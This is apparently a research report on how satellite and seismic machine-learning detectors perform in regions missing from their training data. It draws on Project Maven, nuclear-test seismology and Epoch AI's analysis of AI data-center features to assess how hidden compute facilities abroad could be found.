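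Çağlar and Temizel give scores for each class in Europe, where built-up land reached an F1 of about 80 percent, but only averages for the other two regions. Built-up land is the class most similar to a hidden facility, and its score in those regions could have fallen by more or less than the average.

### Foundation models on unfamiliar ground

Foundation models are now the main hope for better transfer. Developers train these large networks on huge amounts of varied, mostly unlabeled data, then adapt them to particular tasks. A model pretrained on images from the whole world might need few or no labels from a new country. *GEO-Bench-2* (2025) describes this promise and the lack of standard tests for checking it.

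Results so far are mixed and come from tasks very different from finding facilities. *Do Satellites See Commuters?* (2026) tested several pretrained image models on predicting commuting. When the system was applied to the United Kingdom, on a different continent from its training data and without local census figures, two models built around geographic data, AlphaEarth and SatCLIP, scored 0.515 and 0.513. RemoteCLIP, trained on images paired with text, scored 0.388, and the general-purpose image model DINOv3 scored 0.330. This ranking differed sharply from the one in the home test, so a team that chose its model by home results would have chosen badly. BELDE showed the opposite pattern.

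*GeoBS* (2025) measured how unevenly a model's errors are spread across the map. Foundation models for satellite images had more evenly spread errors than models built for a single task. Among the foundation models, CROMA was more accurate than SatMAE in almost every comparison, but its errors were spread much less evenly. A model with higher average accuracy can therefore have worse gaps in particular places.

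Foundation models can also retain a lot of information about where an image was taken. *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings* (2026) trained simple predictors to estimate the positions of 284 farms from embeddings, the numerical summaries that two such models produce from images. Each round of training left out one country's farms. With AlphaEarth's embeddings, the average error for British farms was still only 157 to 189 km, depending on the predictor. For Spain it ranged from 232 to 633 km, though leaving out Spain left just 53 farms to train on.

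These traces could mislead a detector. If a developer takes all the real sites from one country and the harmless examples from everywhere, the detector may partly learn to recognize the country.

For these models, "zero-shot" means only that nobody trained the model on labelled examples from the test country. The pretraining data may well have included unlabelled images of it. This is a reasonable test for a satellite monitor, which can usually photograph the target country even when it can't label anything there. But it would overstate how well the model detects a kind of facility that appears nowhere in the pretraining images.

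Pretraining on ordinary photographs has not closed the gap either. Kalluri and colleagues took networks from 2023 or earlier, pretrained on as many as 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, then fine-tuned them on American photographs and tested them on Asian ones. The pretraining improved accuracy, but the same networks did better when trained on Asian examples.

### How an unchanged building changes in the image

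A building that a detector has already classified correctly can also look unfamiliar in a new image, because pixel values depend on the sensor, its position, the light and the weather as well as on what is on the ground.

Resolution determines which parts of a building can be distinguished in an image. A cooling unit 4 m wide covers about 64 pixels in a half-meter image. At 10 m resolution it covers less than a fifth of one pixel, and its brightness blends with that of the roof, so a detector that relies on cooling units can't make them out.

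Sensors also record different parts of the spectrum. An ordinary color image has three bands (red, green and blue), while Sentinel-2 records 13, including several in the infrared. Living leaves reflect near-infrared light strongly and green paint generally does not, so the extra bands can separate a lawn from a painted roof of similar color. A network trained on 13 bands needs all of them in a fixed order, but the number of bands can vary even within one satellite program. Sentinel-2 images come in a raw version with 13 bands and a version corrected for haze with 12. In *Toward Seasonal Guidelines for Robust Deep-Learning Sentinel-2 Building Detection*, Romaszewski, Drejer and colleagues (2026) had to insert an empty band into the corrected images to keep the others in their places. The correction also changes the values in the other bands, so the same image of a building can give a network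 two different sets of inputs.

Radar images differ more fundamentally. A radar satellite sends microwave pulses and records the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud, and the brightness of a pixel depends on the strength of the echo, not on color. The corner where a wall meets the ground sends a strong echo straight back and appears as a bright line, while smooth pavement deflects the pulse away and appears dark. Almost nothing a detector learns from optical images applies to radar images, so developers normally need separate training data. Radar is also sensitive to angle, as Shaya's vehicle tests showed.

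The seasons change both the light and the ground. In Warsaw, the noon sun is about 61 degrees above the horizon in late June and about 14 degrees in late December. A building 10 m tall casts a noon shadow of 5 or 6 m in June and almost 40 m, or about four Sentinel-2 pixels, in December. Summer leaves can hide a low building that is visible through bare branches in winter. Snow can make a roof the same color as the field beside it, and it also caused problems for the Pentagon's Maven system.

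### The effect of viewing angle

*SpaceNet MVOI* (Weir, Lindenbaum and colleagues, 2019) isolated the effect of viewing angle unusually well. A satellite passing Atlanta in December 2009 took 27 images of the same 665 km² within five minutes, so the buildings, season and sunlight hardly changed. The views ranged from 7.8 to 54 degrees off vertical. Experts outlined 126,747 buildings in the most vertical image, and the researchers used those outlines to train and score networks at every angle.

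The best network had an F1 of 0.62 on views within 25 degrees of vertical, 0.43 between 25 and 40 degrees, and 0.22 beyond 40. It was trained on all the angles, so the drop came from the steeper views being harder, not from a blind spot in the training data. Slanted images are also coarser, with pixels growing from 0.46 m to 1.67 m across, so the researchers retrained the network with every image reduced to 1.67 m. The scores barely changed, at 0.59, 0.41 and 0.22. Most of the loss must therefore come from the geometry of slanted views, in which tall buildings hide their neighbors, walls come into view, and roofs no longer line up with the ground beneath them.

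The scoring rule makes this drop look worse than it would be for a monitor. A detection counted only if its overlap with the true outline was more than half of the area the two covered together. A predicted outline with the right shape fails this test if it is shifted sideways by more than a third of the building's width. Seen from 45 degrees, a roof appears displaced by about the height of the building. Most buildings in the set were no more than about 12 m across, so a shift of 4 m was enough to turn a correct detection into both a false positive and a false negative. A warehouse 150 m wide would still pass with a shift of nearly 50 m, and an error of that size wouldn't matter to an analyst looking for it.

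Networks do worse still when the angle is missing from their training data. *Road Network and Travel Time Extraction from Multiple Look Angles* (2020) used the same Atlanta images to map roads. A network trained only on a view 7 degrees off vertical did reasonably well out to about 25 degrees, but its performance dropped steeply beyond that. Training on every angle was far more robust, but the road score still fell by 65 percent between the near-vertical view and the one at 53 degrees, compared with a published fall of 91 percent for buildings.

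A shift in viewing angle is easier to deal with than a shift in place, because the monitor knows the angle of every image it buys. It can check whether the training data covered that angle, and it can often wait for the satellite to pass more directly overhead.

### Seasons, years and new places

Romaszewski and colleagues note that researchers have rarely measured how the seasons affect building detection. To measure this around Warsaw, they fine-tuned a separate model on each of 65 dates, chose the best for each month, and ran every monthly model on all 65 dates. The test areas ranged from the city center to scattered farmland.

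Their image collection also shows how a seasonal blind spot can arise. The team searched more than six years of Sentinel-2 data for days with little cloud over the area and ended up with nine images from March, eight each from April and September, three from February and two from January. Only 14 percent of the images came from December to February. A detector trained on every clear image would therefore have few examples from the months with the longest shadows and the most snow.

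*Satellite Image Time Series Semantic Change Detection* (Vincent, Ponce and Aubry, 2024) compares how models handle a change of year and a change of place. It uses two worldwide collections of monthly images from 2018 and 2019, with pixels about 3 m across. DynamicEarthNet covers 55 areas and labels six kinds of land cover, while MUDS covers 60 areas and labels only buildings. The researchers tested each model on neighboring ground in the same areas and years, on the same areas a year later, and on areas far from any training image.

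They scored the results by overlap. For each class, they divided the area where the model and the labels agree by the total area that either assigns to the class, and then averaged over the classes. These are the scores of their own model:

| Test | DynamicEarthNet | MUDS |
|---|---|---|
| Same areas, same years | 60.5 | 72.0 |
| Same areas, next year | 61.7 | 71.1 |
| New areas | 38.5 | 66.2 |

Testing on new areas lowered the score by 31.9 percent of its value on DynamicEarthNet and by 10.5 percent on MUDS, averaged over all the models tested. Testing on a new year made almost no difference, but this doesn't measure the effect of season, since the data for both years covered every month.

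Vincent and colleagues think the drop on MUDS was smaller because buildings vary less around the world than other land cover. Results on DynamicEarthNet support this, with the score for artificial surfaces falling by 23.0 percent and the scores for the other classes falling by 49.7 percent on average. But the MUDS figure understates the loss on buildings, because it averages "building" with "not building", which covers most of the ground and is easy to get right. If the score for "not building" stayed the same in new areas, the score for buildings dropped by about 11.6 points, twice the drop in the average.

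In the example MUDS images from new areas, the model missed some buildings but rarely mistook other ground for a building. Missed buildings are the errors that matter most in a search for hidden sites.

Making the model larger improved the overlap score in familiar test areas in both years, but did not significantly improve it in new areas. This result and the similar losses across all the BELDE models suggest that a monitor can't expect to solve the problem just by using a larger model.

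Spotting changes, such as new construction, was much harder than labelling land. On DynamicEarthNet, the model's score for locating changes was 22.4 in the areas and years covered by its training data, 15.3 in the following year and 10.1 in new areas, so here the change of year did matter. On MUDS, only 0.03 percent of pixels changed from one month to the next. No model there clearly beat random labels on the combined measure of change detection, even without any shift. Detecting a facility while it is under construction would depend on change detection, the weakest of these abilities.

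### From land cover to hidden facilities

None of these experiments involved a search for a rare kind of facility. The land-cover models labeled every pixel, the road models received images already centered on a road, and the building detectors had thousands of ordinary houses to find. The percentages therefore don't carry over directly to intelligence work, where the losses could be smaller or larger.

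Performance losses could be smaller for models that detect hidden facilities, because some facilities look more alike from country to country than crops or grassland do. On DynamicEarthNet, performance fell less for artificial surfaces than for natural ones. Intelligence agencies can also use much sharper images than Sentinel-2's and order another picture from a better angle or in a better month.

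A search with a strict threshold can miss sites that a classification test would count as correct. In a test with several classes, a network only has to give the right class its highest score. The Chinese missile search used a threshold of 0.99, so if unfamiliar surroundings lowered a site's score from 0.995 to 0.9, the site would drop off the candidate list even though the network would still classify it correctly.

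The public benchmark closest to detecting hidden facilities is FMoW-WILDS, in which models sort satellite images into 62 categories of building and land use, including military sites, oil and gas facilities and water-treatment plants. *WILDS* (2020) judges models by their performance in their worst region, because a good average can hide a bad regional result. *Accuracy on the Line* used training images from 2002 to 2013 and test images from 2016 to 2018, and found that models usually performed worst in Africa. Africa had the second-fewest training images, but models usually did better in Oceania, which had even fewer, so the number of training images does not reliably predict where a model will fail.

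Continents are also too coarse for monitoring a single country. *OT on the Map* (2026) replaced the benchmark's continents with 25 countries and regions, on the grounds that each continent contains too much variety to count as one domain. Even an accurate figure for a country would average over many types of site. *Good at captioning, bad at counting* (2024) tested GPT-4V, a general-purpose model now long out of date, on FMoW-WILDS images. The model was right 19 percent of the time overall, but it recognized 39 percent of the water-treatment plants and none of the 32 oil and gas facilities. The test measured how hard the categories are and did not compare regions, but it shows that an overall score can be a poor guide to performance on one type of facility.

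For missile sites, researchers could measure the shift more directly by running the China-trained detector on the Egyptian and Russian sites that Marcum and colleagues had already checked. Using the same threshold and grouping step would show how much recall the detector loses in each country.

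## Two monitoring tools used on new ground: Project Maven and test-ban seismology

Two uses of monitoring tools resemble the search for hidden facilities more closely than land-cover mapping does. The Pentagon has used Project Maven's image detectors on several continents since 2017, and seismologists who watch for secret nuclear tests have tried neural networks on regions missing from the training data. Public knowledge of Maven's accuracy comes from journalists and officials. The seismic researchers describe their methods, but they used recordings of past events rather than live monitoring.

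### Maven's first weeks in the field

Project Maven began in April 2017 because the military was collecting more drone video than its analysts could watch. The team trained its first models to detect people, vehicles and buildings, using thousands of hours of archived video from the Middle East. It deployed them that December, as Government Executive reported in *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). In the first few days, the models identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time. After six updates in about eight days, the figure rose to around 80 percent. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the project's director, explained that the new location had more scrub, fewer buildings, and animals that some of the earlier videos had not shown.

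*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the history *Project Maven* by Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, gives a less flattering account. It places the first deployment in Somalia, while Government Executive places it in the Middle East. Special operations troops found the software useless and disconnected it. Later they found some of its detections helpful, and during one raid an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

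Neither account defines its percentages, but both could be accurate, because a model can find most of the objects in view and still raise many false alarms. Suppose a video contained 100 vehicles, and a model flagged 80 of them along with 100 other objects. Its recall would be 80 percent, but 56 percent of its detections would be wrong.

Project Maven analysts could report a model's mistakes by pressing a button marked "train AI". Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, the project's deputy chief, described the button in C4ISRNET's *What the Pentagon is learning from its massive machine learning project* (2018). If a model mistook a palm tree for a person, the analyst pressed the button, and the software saved the video frames before and after the mistake. Other staff relabelled the frames, the developer retrained the model, and the team sent the new version back to the field, sometimes within a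 day. Floyd expected the military to need different models for different parts of the world.

The button was less useful for misses, because analysts had to spot a missed person without the model's help before they could report the error. Maven's analysts could at least watch the video themselves, while reviewers in the Chinese missile search saw only the candidates the detector had chosen.

### Green backgrounds, snow and tanks without turrets

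Manson described larger failures in a Wire China interview, *Katrina Manson on How AI is Changing the Nature of War* (2026). She said that models that had become good enough in deserts could hardly recognize anything in the Philippines, where their accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower. The background there was mostly green and the objects were different, so the drop reflected both context shift and design shift.

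In Ukraine, Project Maven's models had trouble recognizing tanks and couldn't recognize objects in snow. They also couldn't distinguish tanks that had lost their turrets from intact ones, so analysts couldn't use the models to assess the damage from a strike. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent.

Snow mainly changes the surroundings, though it can also cover part of a vehicle. A tank without its turret looks different, and for damage assessment it also needs a different label. A model trained only on intact tanks, all labelled "tank", has no examples from which to learn the difference between a working tank and a wreck. A monitor could face a similar problem with half-built or abandoned facilities.

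The scores began to recover after the team collected more satellite images, including pictures of Russian tanks lined up on the route to Kyiv, and had the companies that supplied the models retrain them. Labelling these images was probably much easier than labelling a hidden site, since nobody doubted what the column was. Manson doesn't say how far the scores recovered, but she says the process took time, which could matter a lot in the opening days of a war.

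*NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024) repeats separate figures that Bloomberg reported for tanks. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent of the time, but Maven's figure dropped to 30 percent in snow. York gives no figure for soldiers in snow, who may also have done worse. The numbers therefore don't show how much of Maven's drop came from missing training data and how much from tanks being harder to see. The recovery after retraining suggests missing data was at least part of the problem.

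Other reports are more favorable. Telegraf.news' *Украинцы обучили искусственный интеллект для войны с Россией* cites the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius as saying that the system could pick out a T-72 tank from a long distance in mud or snow. This is compatible with the lower figures, since a model that recognizes three tanks in ten can still recognize a tank in a demonstration. Kraus recounts that by May 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine with Maven's help, and that it passed 267 on its busiest day. This is good evidence that officers found the system useful, but it doesn't measure recall.

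Collecting more data has not always been enough. In 2023 the military began a large effort to gather images of Chinese vessels and train models on them. The team has since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that can recognize a Chinese destroyer, but Manson says accuracy is still below what anyone would want. Some vessels that carry these models have only one camera, and a drop of sea spray can interrupt the tracking.

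None of the Maven percentages comes from a published test. Manson conducted hundreds of interviews, but the program's budget is classified and the Pentagon has not had to answer public-records requests about it for years. Kraus notes that readers might wonder whether Manson sometimes received a curated view. Manson gives no desert score to compare with the 30 percent in the Philippines, so the size of that drop is unknown.

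The team struggled to measure accuracy, partly because it had no baseline for human analysts. York doesn't say whether the soldiers and the models examined the same images, so Bloomberg's 84 percent for soldiers may not be a fair baseline. Manson also wrote a magazine story about Maven for Bloomberg, so the tank figures and her later account may not be independent. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate, although targeting depends on much more than recognizing objects. The accounts are good evidence that the models failed in new places, but they give only a rough idea of how badly.

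### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Research on nuclear-test monitoring describes its data and methods more fully. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, and its organization in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of sensors. Underground tests shake the ground, so seismometers are the main tool for finding them. Monitors have to detect an event and then decide whether it was an explosion, an earthquake or something else.

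An underground explosion pushes rock outward in every direction. This mostly produces P waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel and reach a station first. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other and produce stronger S waves, which shake the rock from side to side. A high ratio of P-wave to S-wave strength therefore suggests an explosion. The direction of the first movement can also help, because an explosion initially pushes the ground outward on all sides, while an earthquake pushes it outward in some directions and pulls it inward in others.

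*Body‐Wave Methods of Distinguishing between Explosions, Collapses, and Earthquakes* (2018) compares a nuclear test in Nevada with an earthquake recorded at the same station, about 300 km away, and does the same for North Korea's 2017 test and an earthquake in South Korea. In both of these very different places, the explosion has relatively weak Lg waves, which consist largely of S-wave energy trapped in the Earth's crust.

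A neural network can learn such differences from examples, but there are few explosions to learn from. Oancea, Kung and colleagues, in *Enhancing the Nuclear Explosions Waveform Repository*, count 2,157 nuclear explosions between 1945 and 2017. Their repository has recordings of 1,109 of them, up from 677 in 2023, after they added older collections that included digitized analog records. Many of the recordings come from old instruments, and states tested repeatedly at the same sites. Monitors also get no new examples as long as every state obeys the ban.

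### Earthquakes in a region left out of training

For the detection step, seismologists have long used a simple rule called STA/LTA, which compares a short-term average of the signal with a long-term average. The lengths of the two windows vary, but a typical version is:

R = average signal strength over the last second / average signal strength over the last 30 seconds

The program reports a detection when R passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 4 and the background averages 10 units. If a wave arrives and the last second averages 60 units, the 30-second average rises to (29 × 10 + 60) / 30, or about 11.7. R is then about 5.1, so the program reports a detection. A weaker wave averaging 20 units gives an R of about 1.9, and the program doesn't report it.

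This rule has no source domain because it needs no training data and compares each station with its own recent background. It is crude, because a passing truck or a quarry blast can trigger it, and a high R doesn't reveal the cause.

Rehem and Arora (2025), in *Survey in Deep Learning Approaches for Local to Teleseismic Earthquake Detection*, compared the rule with neural networks and presented the results at a CTBTO conference. They assembled about 800,000 two-minute recordings, half containing waves from catalogued events and half containing only background noise. Distances from the source ranged from almost zero to more than 30 degrees around the Earth, or about 3,300 km. They trained four network designs on these recordings but excluded all events that originated in Japan so they could use it as an unfamiliar region.

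The new networks did about equally well at every distance. The original versions of three existing networks (EqTransformer, PhaseNet and CRED), trained only on local events, did poorly overall and clearly worse on events farther away. Since the new networks had similar designs, the training data probably explains most of the difference.

In preliminary results, the best network had an AUC of 0.96, meaning it would score a randomly chosen recording of an event higher than a randomly chosen recording of only noise 96 percent of the time. AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't give the recall at the threshold a monitor would choose. A day of data from one station contains 720 two-minute windows, so a false-positive rate of 1 percent would produce about seven false detections per station per day.

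The results for Japan are harder to interpret, because there are two versions of the conference poster with opposite findings.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Networks' performance on Japanese events | Significant drop | Consistent with other regions |
| Compared with STA/LTA in regions used for training | Better | Better |
| Compared with STA/LTA in Japan | Worse | Better |

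Rehem and Arora first concluded that the networks' dependence on familiar regions severely limited their use for treaty monitoring, which has to cover places with no training data. They suggested that complex models may learn regional characteristics rather than a general representation of earthquakes. In the revised poster, they concluded that networks can remain reliable in new regions if trained on data from diverse regions.

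The revision seems incomplete, since one panel still has the original text about worse performance than STA/LTA. Both versions describe the same recordings, four designs and excluded region, and neither explains why the result changed. The revised conclusion is presumably the researchers' current view, but without an explanation for the reversal, the study is weak evidence in either direction.

Even the favorable version would be a limited test. Japan is only one region, and the researchers describe excluding events that originated there, not stations located there. If Japanese stations recorded events elsewhere that were used in training, the networks had already been trained on those stations' background noise. The networks also had to detect only earthquakes, which are far more plentiful in training data than nuclear explosions.

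*Effective U.S. Event Classification Through Model Ensembling* states that models trained to classify seismic events in one area typically don't generalize well to new areas. Srivastava (2026) also says that purely data-driven models struggle outside the regions in their training data. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination*, got better results in new regions when they gave a network physics-based measurements, such as the P-to-S ratio, along with the recordings.

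### North Korea's six tests

The most encouraging evidence comes from real nuclear tests. In *Global Nuclear Explosion Discrimination Using a Convolutional Neural Network*, Barama, Williams and colleagues (2023) trained a network to sort recordings of P waves into earthquakes, underground nuclear explosions and noise. It was right more than 95 percent of the time on validation data. The researchers kept North Korea's six tests out of the training data, which left no nuclear explosions from that region, and they report that the network still classified the six tests with high accuracy.

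The network in Rehem and Arora's study classified P waves that researchers had already located, while a detector has to find the waves in the background noise. The recordings were also relatively clear. A preprint, *Global nuclear blast discrimination using a convolutional neural network*, explains that noisy recordings made the network less accurate, so the researchers set a minimum signal-to-noise ratio. The 95 percent figure therefore may not apply to faint signals.

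North Korea's tests were also fairly large. They grew from about 1 kiloton in 2006 to about 20 kilotons in 2016. Seismologists at UC Santa Cruz (2019) estimated the 2017 test at about 250 kilotons, at the high end of published estimates. Established methods can detect explosions of about 1 kiloton or more anywhere in the world, according to EarthScope's *Nuclear explosion monitoring gets new dataset*. High accuracy on North Korea's tests doesn't show how well the network would classify a much smaller explosion.

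Physics probably helped as well, since the recordings from Nevada and Korea show how similar the signals from distant test sites can be. But the rock between the explosion and the station also affects the signal, and some earlier models misclassified North Korean tests from 2016 and 2017. Eos, a science magazine, describes a newer method that identified those tests correctly. The Debrief's *Secret Underground Nuclear Tests May Be Obsolete* (2024) puts that method's accuracy at 99 percent, though the method still mistook a couple of explosions for earthquakes.

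Training on explosions from around the world may also have made the network less dependent on any one region's geology. That would fit Rehem and Arora's revised conclusion, but these studies differ in too many ways to separate the effects of task, signal strength, physics and training data. A better test would run the same networks on detection and classification in the same unfamiliar region, using events of several sizes.

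The number of explosions also limits what the North Korean result can show. Each test produced recordings at many stations, but there were only six tests, all at the Punggye-ri site. Even if a network identified all six, its true recall for such tests could be as low as 61 percent, since a network with that recall would still identify all six about 5 percent of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). This calculation treats the tests as independent, but they shared a site, so they provide even less evidence of how the network would perform elsewhere.

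Because test sites are used repeatedly, explosions from one site can appear in both the training and evaluation data. A network might then recognize the effect of the rock between that site and a station, much as the radar networks recognized vehicles from the ground around them. Barama and Kong (2025), in *Global and Regional Explosion Discrimination*, tried to prevent this by splitting the data by source location or individual test. They adapted the earlier network to stations between 5 and 20 degrees from the source and got an accuracy of around 90 percent. This was slightly lower than at longer distances, where recordings vary less, but they judged the models robust for new locations.

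Their training set had 25,170 explosion examples, but they had made three versions of each recording by shifting the arrival time of the P wave, so there were probably about 8,400 original recordings, from a much smaller number of explosions. As in the missile-site search, the copies made the training set larger without adding new sites. In a related talk, *Limits of explosion discrimination for monitoring efforts with machine learning* (2025), Barama and Kong also set out to examine unusual explosions that could confuse the model.

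Accuracy that is excellent for most applications may still be too low for treaty monitoring. In *Nuclear Explosion Monitoring with Machine Learning*, Magana-Zook trained a network on recordings from around the world and reported 98 percent accuracy, 98.56 percent precision and 97.46 percent recall, which means the network missed about one explosion recording in 39. Magana-Zook judged this performance inadequate for a system that handles millions of recordings a day, because false negatives are unacceptable, although false positives are only an annoyance.

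False positives could still be a burden. If the test set had equal numbers of explosions and earthquakes, which would fit the three percentages, the network flagged about 1.4 percent of the earthquakes as explosions. At that rate, it would flag about 14,000 of every million earthquakes.

### How a search for buildings differs

Maven's models and the older earthquake detectors both did badly in conditions missing from their training data, such as snow or distant events. Developers got better results by training on examples of those conditions. They could label those examples correctly because the Russian column was in plain view and seismologists have large catalogues of past earthquakes. But a monitor looking for undeclared data centers in another country may have no confirmed examples to train on.

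Seismologists also get several chances to identify the same event, because seismic waves from an explosion can reach many stations and Barama and Kong's network makes a separate prediction at each one. If the network were wrong at 10 percent of stations and the errors were independent, a majority vote of five stations would be wrong less than 1 percent of the time. The benefit would be smaller in an unfamiliar region, where the same geology could mislead the network at several stations.

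Repeated satellite images of one building are even less independent. They can help if haze or a bad viewing angle caused the first miss. But a detector that doesn't recognize the building's design will probably miss it in every image.

Data centers also vary more in design than tanks or underground explosions do. Factories build tanks in large numbers to the same design, so Maven's models often had to find a familiar type of object in new surroundings. An underground explosion pushes rock outward wherever it happens. But the same computers can go into buildings of many shapes and use several kinds of cooling, so a data center detector used in a new country may face unfamiliar designs as well as unfamiliar surroundings.

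Monitors have more time to find buildings, however. An explosion is over almost immediately, and a tank can move before developers have retrained a model. A large building usually stays in place for years, so once a monitor has confirmed one site of a new design, it can retrain its detector and search new and archived images for others.

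## Data centers outside the United States: which features carry over

A monitor assessing a large foreign building needs to determine whether it is a data center, whether it runs AI, and how much computing capacity it holds. Cooling equipment gives some evidence on all three, but capacity also depends heavily on the type of chip inside, which satellite images don't show.

The most detailed public work on these questions comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI data centers using satellite images, permits and company documents. It counts one or more nearby buildings as an AI data center if they share a hardware owner or operator and run chips specialized for AI. Its database has 96 AI data centers, most of them in the United States, and it estimates that they hold 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity.

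### Analysts instead of a detector

People do most of this work. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts learn about sites from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media. If they know only the city or county, they search satellite images of the area by eye. They use AI tools to find permits and other documents, and statistical models to estimate power from measurements of cooling equipment.

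No published study appears to have tested an automated data-center detector in a country left out of its training data. The Federation of American Scientists describes automated detection of data centers as still mostly conceptual, partly because it would need many training images. The evidence on how well data-center features carry over to other countries therefore consists of individual cases, without measurements of recall.

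Researchers have run this kind of test on offshore platforms. *Deep learning-based object detection of offshore platforms on Sentinel-1 Imagery* (2025) describes a detector trained on radar images from the Caspian Sea, the South China Sea, the Gulf of Guinea and the coast of Brazil. The researchers tested it on regions left out of training and concluded that it generalized to them. The detector's F1 score was 0.85, or 0.90 with artificial images added to the training data. Offshore platforms are easier to detect than data centers, because their metal structure reflects radar strongly and they usually have only water around them.

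A similar test for data centers would have few examples. The database has 96 sites, about as many as the 94 missile sites used to train the Chinese detector, but the data centers vary much more in design. Most of them are in one country, so few would be left for testing in others.

### What physics requires and what builders choose

Epoch AI relies on three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. The first is cooling equipment, usually rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or around the building. The second is a row of backup generators, which look like long boxes and may have exhaust stacks. The third is a substation, where transformers lower the voltage of the incoming electricity.

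Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so in any country, a data center whose computers draw 100 MW has to remove about 100 MW of heat for as long as they run. The power also has to reach the building, normally at high voltage. But engineers can meet both requirements in several ways, and these look different from above.

| Feature | What physics requires | What varies with the builder or country |
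|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment | A way to remove nearly all the heat | Type of equipment, its position, whether it is visible from above |
| Substation | A supply of power at a usable voltage | Open yard or building, distance from the site, grid or private power plant |
| Backup generators | Nothing | Number, fuel, whether they stand in the open |

Backup generators are the feature least certain to carry over, because they protect against power cuts and the computers can run without them. Their total capacity often matches the data center's peak demand but is sometimes much lower, which Epoch AI notes is increasingly common at the largest AI sites. Data centers might have fewer generators in a country with a different grid, or if their owner is willing to tolerate interruptions.

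Requiring all three features can sharply reduce recall when one of them looks different abroad. In an invented example, an analyst can see the cooling equipment at 95 percent of American sites, the generators at 90 percent and the substation at 95 percent, and the three are independent. A rule requiring all three would find 81 percent of American sites. In a country where the substation is visible at only 30 percent of sites and the other rates are the same, it would find 26 percent. Requiring any two would find 99 percent of the American sites and 90 percent of the foreign ones, but would flag more factories and hospitals.

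The Federation of American Scientists advises identifying these features in images with pixels no larger than 50 cm. The small fans on an air-cooled chiller, a machine that cools water and releases the heat into the air, usually become distinct only when pixels are smaller than 30 cm.

### American sites that break the pattern

The standard Amazon Web Services building has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI can't apply its cooling model to this design. It expects the design to become less practical as computers use more power in the same space, but a monitor looking for rows of fans could still miss the existing buildings. These buildings are an important exception to Ben Cottier's claim, in Epoch AI's *Five AI Data Centers Will Hit 1 GW in 2026* (2025), that cooling equipment makes large data centers discoverable.

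The analysts did find Amazon buildings of this kind in Mississippi. A *New York Times* article had reported Amazon data centers in Madison County, so they searched images of the county, found a large area of newly cleared land, and compared the buildings there with an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. The comparison worked because Amazon reuses its designs. The analysts also knew which county to search and had a confirmed example from the same company, but a monitor would have neither for the first site of a new foreign design.

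Epoch AI made a different error with Fairwater, a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin. It first put the site at 1.5 GW because its analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. A cooling tower evaporates water, which generally carries away much more heat than blowing air over dry coils. For example, seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, provide about 210 MW of cooling. At Colossus 2, an xAI data center in Memphis, Tennessee, SemiAnalysis counted 119 air-cooled chillers in August 2025 and put their capacity at about 200 MW. One of the Omaha towers therefore removes as much heat as about 18 of these chillers, partly because it is larger.

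The Fairwater mistake is a case of concept shift, because similar-looking fans mean different things depending on the machine beneath them. The analysts doubted the 1.5 GW figure because it was unrealistic for a building of that size. They might not have noticed a smaller error, such as an estimate 50 percent too high.

Colossus 2 was also unusual in its building and power supply. xAI started by buying a warehouse, so the shape of the main building would not have revealed its purpose. SemiAnalysis found no on-site substation in the August 2025 image. The first power came from gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, according to Jacobs in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center*. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio combines weatherproof tents, rented data-center space and the company's traditional buildings, according to beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America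 for Hidden Datacenters*.

All of these sites are in the United States, so a detector trained on one American company's buildings could have blind spots even within the country.

### Enclosed substations and other differences abroad

American substations usually look like gray slabs covered with boxes and cables. Epoch AI notes that in China and some other countries, a rectangular building often covers the substation, leaving only the outgoing cables visible. The Federation of American Scientists reports that substations may also be indoors in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates. A detector trained on open American substations would have learned the wrong appearance for these sites, but an analyst who knows this can look for the power lines.

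Even one foreign company's data centers can look very different from each other. Huawei's largest, in the Chinese province of Guizhou, resembles a European town, with a clock tower and an arched bridge, according to The Standard's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI*. Its data center in Wuhu stacks cooling, computing, power and backup systems on four levels, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила четырёхуровневый 3D-ЦОД в качестве эталона для ИИ-кластеров*. A monitor looking for a row of generators beside a low building might not recognize the Wuhu building.

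Many features are the same outside the United States, though. A Huawei design manual shows diesel generators and cooling towers, which are also found at American sites. Huawei says it treats the data center as a standard product to build in large numbers, ServerNews reports. If it does, its newer sites may look alike, as Amazon's do.

The order of construction can also differ. The Federation of American Scientists lists eight stages, with the roof and outer walls before the cooling equipment and substations. But Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, an entry on a Chinese campus in Inner Mongolia, describes five buildings that had chillers in February 2025, before any of their roofs were complete. An analyst who took chillers as a sign that a building was nearly ready would have been wrong about at least one of the five, which was still not operating in March 2026.

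The usual order also means that a site may show no distinctive features early on. The Federation of American Scientists followed the Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates, planned as 20 halls of 5 MW each. An image from May 2024, five months before the company announced the project, showed only two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units. By October, free Sentinel-2 images showed the outline of the site and the start of a road. Even then, an analyst who hadn't seen the announcement would have had little reason to suspect a data center.

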